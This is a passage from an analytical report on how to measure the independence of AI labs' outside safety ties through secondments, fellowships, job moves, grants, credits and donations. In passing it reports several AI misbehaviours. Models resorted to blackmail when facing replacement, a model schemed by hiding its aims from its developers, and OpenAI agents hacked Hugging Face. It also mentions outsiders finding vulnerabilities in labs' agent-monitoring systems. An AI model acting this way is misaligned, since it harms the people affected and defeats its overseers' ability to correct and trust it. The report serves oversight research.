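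People who change employers distort the figures most, because they can create an outside tie without anyone at the lab deciding to work with an outsider. A lab researcher who leaves for a nonprofit may spend another year finishing papers with former colleagues, and each paper looks like collaboration between the lab and the nonprofit. A doctoral student who joins a lab may publish a thesis chapter with a university supervisor under the lab's name. If the Columbia students are right that people who move between sectors connect much of the field, such cases are common. An assessor can look up each outside co-author's employment history, mark anyone who worked at the lab in, say, the three years before the paper or joined it in the year after, and report the lab's figures with and without them. If excluding these people removes most of the outside ties, those ties mostly reflected hiring and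 departures.

A co-authorship network also omits the help a lab gives to outsiders who publish on their own. A lab might give a critic access to an unreleased model and let her publish the results without a lab author or a lab veto. The network would not record this, although a lab that isn't serious about safety would find it much harder to imitate than a joint paper.

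## Measuring secondments, fellowships and researchers placed inside labs

Some outside researchers work inside a lab without writing a paper with its staff. In March 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that a METR employee had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. A simple count of people would combine this visitor with the 200 or more fellows Anthropic has trained since early 2025, and one visitor hardly changes that total. Assessors therefore need to separate the different ways people move between labs and other organisations.

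### Four flows of people

| Flow | What it could show about the lab | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders placed in a lab | Willingness to let others see its faults | The outsider gets rare access, and the lab gets scrutiny it may not have to pay for |
| Lab staff placed in an institute or government | Willingness to give up skilled people for public work | The host gets expertise, and the lab gets contacts and early knowledge of policy |
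| Lab staff mentoring outside trainees | Willingness to spend staff time on the wider field | Trainees get skills, mentors get research help, and the lab gets a look at possible recruits |
| Permanent job moves | Whether safety researchers want to join the lab and stay there | Mainly the new employer |

A secondment is a temporary placement in which the person remains employed by their home organization. A METR employee working at Anthropic and an OpenAI engineer on loan to a ministry are both secondees, but the METR placement exposes a lab to an outsider, while the OpenAI placement gives a lab a presence in government.

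One person can appear in several flows. A trainee who later takes a job at the lab needs two entries, one for the mentoring and one for the job move. The lab decides whether to admit a visitor or lend an employee, so those decisions can be signals from the lab. A safety researcher's resignation is not, because the researcher makes that decision, although a run of resignations may be good evidence that something is wrong at the lab.

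### What to measure

A freedom-of-information request to Britain's statistics office, published as ONS's *FOI reference*, is a good model for recording secondments. The request covered each secondee's home organisation, start and end dates, and remit, and whether the office had paid for the secondee. For labs, an assessor also needs to know what the person could access, who could publish the results, and where the person worked a year later.

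Person-months can be calculated from the dates by multiplying the months each person spent on the placement by the fraction of their working time it took. techUK's *DSIT opportunities*, a notice from a British trade association, advertised 25 part-time secondments of 12 months each in government. That is 300 person-months if they are counted as full-time, but 120 if "part-time" means two days a week. Short visits can be ambiguous too. Semafor reported that three outside investigators spent "a total of six days" at OpenAI in 2026. That is 18 person-days if all three attended every day, but 6 if the total is the sum of their separate attendances.

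Access is harder to put on a scale. It can be roughly ranked, from products anyone can buy, to early or free use of models, to the same model access as employees, to internal systems such as monitoring software. Multiplying person-months by a score for each level would imply that, say, four months at a low level equal one month at a high one, and nobody has a basis for choosing that ratio. It is better to report the person-months at each level separately.

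Net flow applies to permanent moves:

net flow into the lab = arrivals from outside bodies − departures to outside bodies.

Net flow is the number of safety researchers who join a lab minus the number who leave. Dividing it by arrivals plus departures gives a ratio between −1, when people only leave, and +1, when people only arrive. If 12 safety researchers join a lab from universities and nonprofits and 4 leave for them, the net flow is +8 and the ratio is 8/16, or +0.5. A lab with two arrivals and two departures has the same net flow as one with fifty of each, so the assessor should report both arrivals and departures. To calculate the flow between sectors, the assessor adds up the moves for all the labs, leaving out those from one lab to another.

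These measures can rank the same two ties in opposite orders. In an invented example, a lab runs a four-month, full-time fellowship for 30 trainees, who cannot use its internal systems. It also gives one researcher from a nonprofit access to those systems for three weeks. A year later, 12 of the trainees work at the lab and the researcher is back at the nonprofit.

| Measure | 30 trainees | One researcher inside |
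|---|---|---|
| Person-months | 120 | 0.7 |
| Person-months with internal access | 0 | 0.7 |
| Who pays | The lab | The nonprofit |
| Who may publish | Trainees, jointly with lab mentors | The nonprofit, after the lab checks for trade secrets |
| Share working outside the lab a year later | 60% | 100% |
| Net flow into the lab | +12 | 0 |

The trainees account for about 170 times as many person-months as the researcher, but the researcher rates higher on access, independent pay and return. Adding the two gives 120.7 person-months, and that total would have barely changed if the lab had refused to admit the researcher. Yet the researcher's visit is the stronger signal of safety culture, because the researcher might publish something damaging.

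### Researchers who have worked inside labs

METR's visit to Anthropic is among the best-documented placements. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher worked inside the company with access to internal systems and tested the software that Anthropic uses to detect severe misbehaviour by its agents. The test covered only a subset of the company's monitoring and security systems, and an assessor would want to know who chose the subset. The work uncovered several new vulnerabilities, and METR published an account of it.

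The researcher was on METR's staff throughout. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. It therefore has strong financial independence in paying its staff, but less in obtaining the model access it uses for research.

In October 2026, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, also found new vulnerabilities. If all three visitors worked full-time, the two exercises total about two person-months. That is very little labour, but each lab gave visitors access to its systems to look for faults, and the public learned that they had found some.

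Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*, a 2025 grading sheet, credits Anthropic with an earlier arrangement that gave Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, employee-level access to models for his own research. It lists no comparable case at the six other companies it covers. The sheet dates the announcement to 2023, but Greenblatt's project used Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. He wanted to show that a model could start scheming, or hiding its aims from its developers, without much prompting from the experimenter.

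Anthropic paid Greenblatt as a contractor. He had asked for as little pay as possible and received less than he otherwise would have, with no shares in the company. His contract did not bar him from disparaging Anthropic, but it forbade him to disclose confidential information without written permission, including information he created during the work. Read literally, that covers his own results. Anthropic's communications staff also looked over his message announcing the arrangement.

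Greenblatt argued that outsiders with this kind of access are freer from a lab's influence than its employees are, and that the lab has less control over how people hear about their research. A critic replied that most of the conflict of interest remains, since anyone who hopes for access again has a reason not to criticise the lab. Greenblatt accepted that this is a problem for all research that depends on labs, but thought having no job or shares at stake reduces it substantially. The critic thought the question was mostly a matter of intuition. The project led to a published demonstration of troubling behaviour in Anthropic's own model, so the access did not prevent an awkward result. But members of Anthropic's safety team had helped with the work and wanted it done, so the project is weaker evidence about how the company would treat a result its own researchers disliked.

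The same dispute came up after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR's report, reposted as beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), identifies the three investigators who visited OpenAI as two METR employees and Greenblatt, who was working for METR under contract. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. A reader commenting on the report objected that a company able to redact a report and withdraw future access has editorial control, and that no other industry would call the result independent. METR's statement addresses the redactions, but it cannot show whether the prospect of losing access influenced what the investigators wrote.

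METR now lists Greenblatt as a member of its technical staff. He has had inside access at two labs while working with two nonprofits, so an assessor who counts placements rather than people would overstate how many outsiders the labs have admitted. Some placements may also be unannounced. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and that they refer to it by a codename. An outside assessor cannot use secret placements, though they may be better evidence of a lab's priorities than announced ones because they do nothing for its reputation.

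### Lab staff in government

Few, if any, secondments between labs and the UK AI Security Institute are public. The *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*, which the institute's predecessor issued in 2023, named two secondees, both founders of a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists what Google DeepMind and the institute would do together under a new agreement, including sharing models and data, publishing jointly and holding technical discussions, but the list does not include exchanging staff. An assessor could try to find out whether such secondments exist by sending the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a request like the one to the statistics office.

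That department does take people from outside organisations. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that two institutes and the technology firm Faculty had placed people there. In one case, the Tony Blair Institute hired the civil servant in charge of the government's AI programme and then seconded them straight back to their old job. A record that listed only the home employer would show a think-tank expert on secondment to government, but not that the think tank had just hired that person from the government.

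Large AI companies lend staff to the American government on a bigger scale, but mostly for other purposes. The US Tech Force, a programme to modernise federal computing, aims to recruit 1,000 people, some of them from partner companies. OPM, the federal personnel office, lists Google's public-sector business, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the partners. According to Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025), employees of these companies can take two years' leave, keep their shares and share options, and then return. The government gets engineers it might struggle to hire, who go back to their companies knowing how federal agencies work. These secondments have little to do with safety culture, so they are worth recording but not counting as safety ties.

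Funding can also look like a secondment. *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* (Dunton, 2026) describes a group of "AI fellows" who will spend a year building software for British public services at Meta's expense. This is a donation rather than a secondment unless the fellows come from Meta's own staff.

### Fellowships and mentoring

The Anthropic Fellows Program accounts for far more time than all known placements inside labs. Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, which comes to roughly 800 person-months at the current length of four months each. Anthropic pays for the fellows and their computing, and the fellows choose from project ideas that its researchers pitch. More than 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship. The announcement doesn't mention access to internal systems, so the record should list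 that access as "unknown".

OpenAI (2026) says members of its new Safety Fellowship "will not have internal system access". They get a stipend, credits for OpenAI's models, a mentor from the company, and a desk in Berkeley if they want one. The first round runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and OpenAI expects each fellow to produce substantial work, such as a paper or a dataset. The company describes the programme as support for independent research, but because it pays and mentors the fellows, their independence from it is limited during the programme.

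Labs have less control over MATS, the fellowship programme whose papers complicated the Columbia students' network. The programme runs for 12 weeks, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that it has trained 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but also from the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Redwood. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 sheet recorded "a high number" of mentors from Anthropic and from Google DeepMind, one from OpenAI, and none from Meta, xAI or the two Chinese companies it covered.

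These differences are large enough to note, but "a high number" is imprecise. The assessor can count the mentors from each lab on MATS's list and divide by the size of that lab's safety team, where the lab discloses it. Counting mentoring hours would be better still, since one mentor may see a fellow every day and another once a fortnight. It also matters whether the lab gives its staff working time for mentoring, because mentoring done at weekends is more evidence about the staff than about the lab.

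### Recruitment or commitment?

More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined Anthropic full-time, as one would expect if the fellowship were a four-month job interview. Hiring fellows also makes the fellowship a reducible cost, meaning one that Anthropic can offset later, and so a weaker signal of safety culture.

Fellows from independent programmes seem to spread out more than Anthropic's do. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the online profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine programmes, including MATS. About 80% were still working in AI safety, most at nonprofits. That leaves fewer than 40% of the whole group doing safety work at labs, governments, universities and other companies combined. By comparison, Anthropic hired over 35% of its own fellows.

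The comparison is rough because Clay judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, used AI tools to extract some of the data, and could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Several of the nine programmes also train people for policy work or journalism, and a lab's research teams would be unlikely to hire them. Still, the gap is in the direction the recruitment explanation predicts.

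A lab can hire many of its fellows and still be committed to safety. Anthropic says that the fellows it hired went to work on AI safety, and a lab that took safety seriously would want more people to do that. The programme also accepts only about 1.6% of applicants, according to an estimate cited in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), so many fellows would probably have had offers from labs without it.

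The fellows' projects fit both explanations. One group tested 16 leading models from several companies in simulated offices and found that models across the labs would resort to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. A lab interested only in recruitment could have chosen a less embarrassing subject. Another fellow developed a way to quickly block new attacks on a model's safeguards, which became a key part of the protections Anthropic needed to release its models.

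It would help to know which teams the fellows joined and whether they stayed, but MATS publishes less about this than it appears to. *Apply to MATS 9.0* reports that more than 200 alumni work at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK institute, METR and Redwood. The figure combines labs with the bodies that examine them, so nobody can use it to calculate a net flow between the two.

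Some trainees end up making models more capable. When a reader asked, Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647, or 4.5%, worked at leading labs outside the safety teams. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, based on a 2024 survey, quotes three alumni who said they were working on capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, and one of those two also did alignment work. These numbers are small, but they come from people's first few years after training, and Clay's estimate leaves out anyone who joined a safety team and later moved to product work.

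On this evidence, a lab-run fellowship is a fair sign that the lab wants to do more safety research, but weak evidence that it welcomes scrutiny. Labs could better demonstrate commitment by publishing how many former fellows work on safety two years later, at the lab and elsewhere. Mentoring through an independent programme is somewhat better evidence that a lab supports the wider field, because other employers have an equal chance to hire the trainees.

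### The revolving door

Permanent moves link labs closely with the government bodies that test their models. The UK AI Security Institute says that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led teams at leading labs. According to Irving's *Reflections on AISI*, he left DeepMind to join the institute in December 2023 and started work in April 2024. He later announced that he would leave to found a nonprofit. A net-flow table should count his move to the institute as one departure from a lab to government, and omit his next move because it does not involve a lab.

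Very short appointments also need a rule. Collin Burns left Anthropic in 2026 to head the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Khanna (2026) wrote in *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* that the administration had ousted him after four days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted when it realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. A count of job moves would record a tie between the lab and the centre, although the episode mainly shows that Anthropic and the government were on bad terms. Requiring at least three months in the new post would exclude it.

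When people move in the other direction, from the evaluator to the lab, the more familiar worry is that evaluators will go easy on a future employer. The best evidence comes from credit rating analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts and sometimes go to work for a company they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies and found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs. It found no sign that they inflated the ratings of the other companies they covered, so general leniency is an unlikely explanation.

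The prospect of a job can also improve an evaluator's work. Kempf (2020) found in *The Job Rating Game* that investment banks were more likely to hire the more accurate rating analysts. An AI lab that wants good safety researchers might likewise hire the evaluator who found the most faults. A high rate of moves from evaluators to labs is therefore a reason to check the evaluators' reports, but not enough to discredit them.

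The equivalent check for AI would take evaluators who later joined a lab and compare what they wrote about its model with what others wrote about the same model, and with what they themselves wrote about other labs. Too few outsiders currently examine each model for a statistical comparison. An assessor can at least list the people who evaluated a lab's models and joined the lab within two years, and ask whether the organisations they left require staff to disclose job discussions with a lab and to stop working on its models once those discussions begin.

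## Tracing grants, credits and AI wealth

A researcher who never works at a lab can still depend on it financially. Support may reach her through a fund with a neutral name, as free use of a model, or as a gift from someone who got rich from the lab's shares. To trace it, an assessor starts with the researcher's accounts and works back one source at a time, recording at each step who picks the recipients and who can stop the support.

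| Route | Who picks the recipients | Who can stop the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grant from a lab | The lab | The lab, usually at renewal |
| Pooled fund with a separate administrator | The administrator | Each contributor, by not paying into the next round |
| Credits and model access | The lab | The lab, at any time unless a contract prevents it |
| Donations by staff or shareholders | The donor, or an adviser the donor trusts | The donor, though a fall in the share price can have the same effect |

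These differences matter most when a researcher publishes something damaging. A lab that gives her credits can turn down her next request. A lab that pays into a pooled fund would have to persuade the administrator to drop her, or leave the fund and hurt the other recipients, which people would notice. A donor with shares in the lab may not want to punish her, but her grant could still shrink if the shares collapse.

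### Sums and terms

| Programme | Sum | Part from AI companies | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27M | £5.6M ($7.5M) from OpenAI; up to £5M in cloud credits from Amazon; Anthropic's and Microsoft's sums unknown | 60 projects chosen |
| AI Safety Fund, December 2025 round | Over $5M | Unpublished share from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Paid to 11 recipients |
| Multi-agent safety call, June 2026 | Up to $10M | Unpublished share from Google DeepMind | Awards due in autumn 2026 |
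| Anthropic's and OpenAI's researcher credits | About $1,000 per researcher | All | Running |
| Thinking Machines' credit grants | Up to $50,000 each | All | Launched in August 2026 |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100M in public money, plus up to £200M in credits and access | All the credits and access | Announced in October 2026 |

An assessor should total money paid and money pledged separately. A pledge of "up to $10 million" sets a maximum, and a programme that makes few awards may spend far less.

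The sample record above listed the terms of OpenAI's donation to the Alignment Project as "unknown", but OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* supplies some of them. The UK AI Security Institute runs the selection, and Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant. OpenAI states that it does not influence the process and that its money pays for more of the proposals that had already passed expert review, which would leave it little chance to steer that review. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the fund, but the total share from companies is higher, because the UK AI Security Institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business as backers. The British government's launch announcement in July 2025 put Amazon's contribution at up to £5 million, in cloud computing credits rather than cash.

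These terms are good evidence that the recipients are independent of OpenAI, but weaker evidence of whether OpenAI welcomes scrutiny. The projects, typically worth £50,000 to £1 million, range from complexity theory to cognitive science. Few are likely to embarrass the company, so a lab with plenty to hide could make the same donation at little risk.

Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that the fund would open a second round in summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

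A record of AI Safety Fund grants needs the date of each one, because the fund kept its name when control of it changed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, support the fund together with several philanthropies. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* described it as independently administered by an outside organisation, Meridian Prime. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Forum took over after the Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, so the companies' own association now runs the fund. The December 2025 round chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals and awarded them an average of at least $450,000 each. Two of the recipients, Apollo Research and SecureBio, test OpenAI's models.

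Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) invited proposals on the risks that arise when AI agents from many organisations interact. Its partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* puts the maximum grant at $300,000 in one tier and $1 million in the other. Neither announcement divides the $10 million among the partners, so the correct entry for Google DeepMind's share is "unknown, at most $10 million" rather than an equal split.

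Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for Tinker, the company's service for retraining models, to people who study the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Suggested topics include whether a model's safeguards survive retraining by someone else, and how much harm a model could do after release. Such work could produce unwelcome findings about the company's own open models, so a company that wasn't serious about safety would have more reason to avoid funding it than to avoid funding complexity theory. The company also has less power to stop a critic, because a researcher who lost the credits could keep the model and pay for computing elsewhere.

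The UK biosecurity lab has by far the largest company contributions, none of them in cash. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits as well as model access, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The government's announcement set no period for its own £100 million and gave no start date. The period matters for the companies' contributions too, since £100 million is £50 million a year over two years but £10 million a year over ten.

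### What credits cost the lab

A lab that gives away $1,000 of credits gives up less than $1,000 unless the recipient would have bought the same usage anyway. An estimate of the cost is

cost to the lab = *L* × *r* × [(1 − *m*) + *d* × *m*].

Here *L* is the list price of the credits and *r* is the fraction of them the recipient uses. The gross margin *m* is the fraction of the price the lab keeps after paying to serve the customer, and *d* is the fraction of the usage the recipient would otherwise have paid for. Usage that replaces a sale costs the lab the full price, while other usage costs it only the computing.

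PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter of 2026 at about 44%. If a researcher uses 80% of a $1,000 grant and would otherwise have paid for a tenth of that usage, the grant costs Anthropic 1,000 × 0.8 × (0.56 + 0.1 × 0.44), or about $480. At the same margin, £100 million of credits would cost Anthropic £56 million if the biosecurity lab used them all and would otherwise have bought none, and £28 million if it used half.

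These figures are rough because a gross margin reflects the average cost of serving customers, which can be very different from the cost of one more query. An extra query costs almost nothing when chips stand idle at night. When chips are scarce, a free query may displace a paying customer, and its cost approaches the list price. An assessor should therefore give a range.

The list price of credits is the better measure of the recipient's dependence, because she would have to pay it if the lab stopped giving them to her. Access to an unreleased model has no list price, and no one else sells it, so the record should list days of access to a named model rather than a sum of money.

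Cost also has to be set against the lab's means. DIGIT questioned how seriously OpenAI and the other backers take the Alignment Project, since £27 million is a rounding error beside the trillions going into AI development. The disproportion is real, but that comparison sets one fund against the spending of a whole industry. A better measure is

outside research ratio = a lab's yearly spending on outside safety research / its yearly research budget.

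A lab with a $500 million research budget that pays outsiders $5 million is giving them 1% of it. For a lab with a $10 billion budget, the same $5 million is 0.05%.

Where a lab's research budget is unavailable, its revenue can serve as a stopgap. The Next Web's *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. At the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement, £100 million is about $134 million, which is 0.8% of that revenue at list price and about 0.5% at estimated cost. The annual share would be far lower if the lab's work lasts several years.

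### Budget share and concentration

A grant that is trivial to a lab can be decisive for a small nonprofit. Budget share measures this as the fraction of the recipient's yearly resources that one source provides. Concentration describes how the budget divides among sources. A standard measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use for market power. It is the sum of the squared budget shares, and 1 divided by the index gives the effective number of funders. Five equal funders give an index of 0.2 and an effective number of 5.

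In this invented example, a nonprofit that tests AI models has resources worth $10 million a year.

| Source | Amount | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation A | $7.0M | 70% | 0.490 |
| Foundation B | $1.0M | 10% | 0.010 |
| A lab's credits, at list price | $1.0M | 10% | 0.010 |
| Pooled fund, half of it the same lab's money | $0.6M | 6% | 0.004 |
| Government contract | $0.4M | 4% | 0.002 |
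| Total | $10.0M | 100% | 0.515 |

The nonprofit has five funding sources, but its effective number of funders is only 1.9. If Foundation A left, the nonprofit would be short $7 million a year, and its $3.5 million in reserves would cover that gap for six months. That figure is worth reporting beside the index because it shows how long the staff could hold out in a dispute with their main funder.

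Tracing the money further back can show that funding is more concentrated than it first appeared. Suppose Foundation B gets all its money from Foundation A. The two then count as one source with a share of 80%, and the effective number falls to 1.5. Real programmes have such links. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* reports that a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, pays for the nonprofit's own grants to researchers. A researcher with one grant from FAR.AI and another from Coefficient therefore has a single original source, even though her CV lists two funders.

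The lab in the example supplies 13% of the nonprofit's resources, counting its credits and half of the pooled grant. That figure understates the lab's power if most of the nonprofit's projects need the lab's unreleased models. If 8 of 12 projects would stop without those models, the lab can stop two thirds of the projects by withdrawing access. An assessor should therefore ask what share of projects need a lab's cooperation, as well as what share of the budget the lab supplies.

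### Two evaluators' policies

METR and Apollo Research both test labs' models, but they take opposite views on payment.

| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from AI companies | Accepts none | Generally asks for a fair market rate |
| Other support from companies | Accepts free model use but no money | Accepts no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
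| Donations from lab employees | Cannot accept them from staff of frontier AI companies | Published norms set no rule |
| Conflicts of interest | Discloses in its reports any that it cannot remove | Keeps staff with a financial interest in an organisation out of its evaluation |

METR argues that independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising, set standards for evidence about AI risks, and keep its work accurate. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors, pooled funds and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. Refusing lab money makes it harder for METR to compete with labs for staff. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an appeal for donations to METR, that fundraising limits whom it can hire, given what AI companies pay.

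Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the view that evaluation should become an industry like larger, established ones, in which evaluators earn a fair return. Apollo accepts market-rate pay for now and is open to other mechanisms later. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome or the job would misrepresent its findings. A fee also has the advantage of being a known price for a defined task, whereas a general grant can create a vaguer sense of obligation.

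Neither policy removes a lab's power over the evaluator. A lab that disliked Apollo's report could withhold the next contract and access to its next model. It could also withhold model access from METR, and Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives. METR depends less on any single lab but more on donors, while Apollo can support itself without donors by selling its services to the companies it evaluates.

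METR's policy has also become stricter. When Barnes wrote, METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. An assessor reading an older METR report should apply the policy in force at the time.

Apollo's rule against outside grants covers only grants from organisations that it evaluates. The AI Safety Fund, which gave Apollo a grant for work on software that detects scheming by AI agents, is not one of them. The grant may still seem to conflict with the rule because OpenAI, whose models Apollo tests, pays into the fund. But philanthropies pay into it too, and applicants had to compete. The timing also favours Apollo, since the call for proposals closed in January 2025, before Meridian announced its closure and ten months before Apollo published its norms.

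On that evidence, Apollo did not break its published rule. But someone who read the rule as a promise to take only fees from labs would be mistaken about where Apollo's money comes from. The grant belongs in the record as an indirect financial tie to four companies, with the amount marked "unknown". The round's average of about $450,000 indicates only its likely scale. Apollo could resolve most of the doubt by publishing the amount, the date of the award and any conditions on publication.

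### When philanthropy rests on AI shares

METR's rule on donations would not catch every dollar that originates at a lab, because it does not mention outside investors or former employees. Their donations can create a dependence that no grant agreement records. If a foundation holds shares in a lab and spends a fixed fraction of its assets each year, its grants rise and fall with the lab's value:

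loss to the recipient = grant × fraction of the foundation's assets in the lab's shares × fall in the share price.

Suppose Foundation A in the example keeps 40% of its assets in the lab's shares, the share price halves, and the foundation's $7 million grant shrinks in proportion to its assets. The nonprofit loses $1.4 million (7 × 0.4 × 0.5), which is more than the $1.3 million it gets from the lab through credits and the pooled fund, even though the lab made no decision about the nonprofit.

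Redwood Research is a real case with some of the same features. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, before OpenAI brought Redwood in to analyse its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient had supported Redwood in 2021 and later recommended a grant of $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7 million a year. Calculating the $36 million grant's share of Redwood's budget would require knowing the period it covers and how much Redwood spends each year.

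Coefficient's main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that in 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit so that they would not profit personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If the nonprofit still holds the shares, a rise in their price increases what it can give away. It is not publicly known whether any of that money reaches Coefficient or Redwood, so the fraction in the formula is unknown.

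The possible bias also depends on which lab Redwood is examining. A funder with an interest in Anthropic's success would have no financial reason to want a lenient report on OpenAI, a competitor, and might gain from a harsh one. The conflict would be more direct if Redwood examined Anthropic. An assessor should therefore record such links separately for each lab. There is no evidence that Coefficient tried to influence the OpenAI investigation.

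Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* deals mainly with its staff. People who investigate grants must disclose close relationships and financial interests, and may have to withdraw from a decision. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list. The rules are sensible for individuals, but they don't address a conflict arising from the main donors' wealth.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. That is more plausible as a forecast than as a description of the money spent so far. Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune has supplied most of what Coefficient has given away. In remarks on the Stanford PACS site, Tuna said that other donors provided more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion Coefficient directed in 2025. The projection of about $40 billion a year in new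 philanthropy covers all causes, from malaria to animal welfare, and assumes that donors will spend a tenth of their new assets each year.

Independent research already depends on a few funders, wherever their wealth comes from. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest that relies partly on guesses, puts Coefficient's 2025 grants for AI safety at $400 million, nearly three quarters of the total for the funders it lists. The effective number of funders was about 1.8. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps only 30 to 60 people worldwide select AI safety grants.

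The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 raise the effective number to about 2.7, but much of the increase comes from an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Without that money, the number is about 2.1. The foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*), so a grant from it is a financial tie to a body that controls a lab. An index of concentration treats this foundation like any other funder, so the field can appear to be becoming more independent when part of the new money comes from a lab's controlling shareholder. The assessor should therefore report the share of funding from bodies with large holdings in AI companies next to the index.

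### What the 2026 listings changed

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The offer price implied a value of $1.5 trillion. PitchBook reported that OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a listing, but the large change so far is at Anthropic.

Anthropic's IPO made it easier to value promises to donate its shares. The company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, puts the company's value at $1.75 trillion after one day of trading. If the founders' holdings rose in proportion, their pledge grew by almost $19 billion that day without any charity receiving money. The record should therefore list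 a pledge of shares as a number of shares or a percentage, with a dated price.

Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to The Next Web, but Pollard reports that many cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. It is also unclear how much of this wealth will go to AI safety, since donors at Anthropic may prefer global health or animal welfare.

Matched donations will be difficult to classify. Under a scheme for early employees, Anthropic added three dollars for each dollar they gave, so a gift of $100,000 brought a charity $400,000. The employee picked the charity, but Anthropic supplied most of the money, so an assessor should record $100,000 from the employee and $300,000 from Anthropic as separate entries. Some employees will also give through donor-advised funds, accounts from which a sponsoring charity makes grants on the donor's advice.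 The recipient's records may then list the fund instead of the employee, and the assessor has to ask who recommended the grant.

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic will own the fund outright through a limited liability company, so it resembles a direct grant programme more than an independent foundation. Olson reports that much of Anthropic's safety research will stay inside the company and that the fund could be spent on issues such as AI's effects on jobs. The fund will add to Anthropic's total for outside safety research only when it makes grants for that work.

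For an assessor, a more immediate benefit of the listing is better data. American rules require listed companies to publish audited accounts, which can replace PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's margin and provide a research budget figure for the outside research ratio. The accounts won't show how much of that budget goes to safety or which charities employees support. To trace employees' gifts, the assessor still has to start from the recipients' accounts, and should check them again after the restrictions on share sales end in spring 2027.

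## Measuring shared workshops and joint statements

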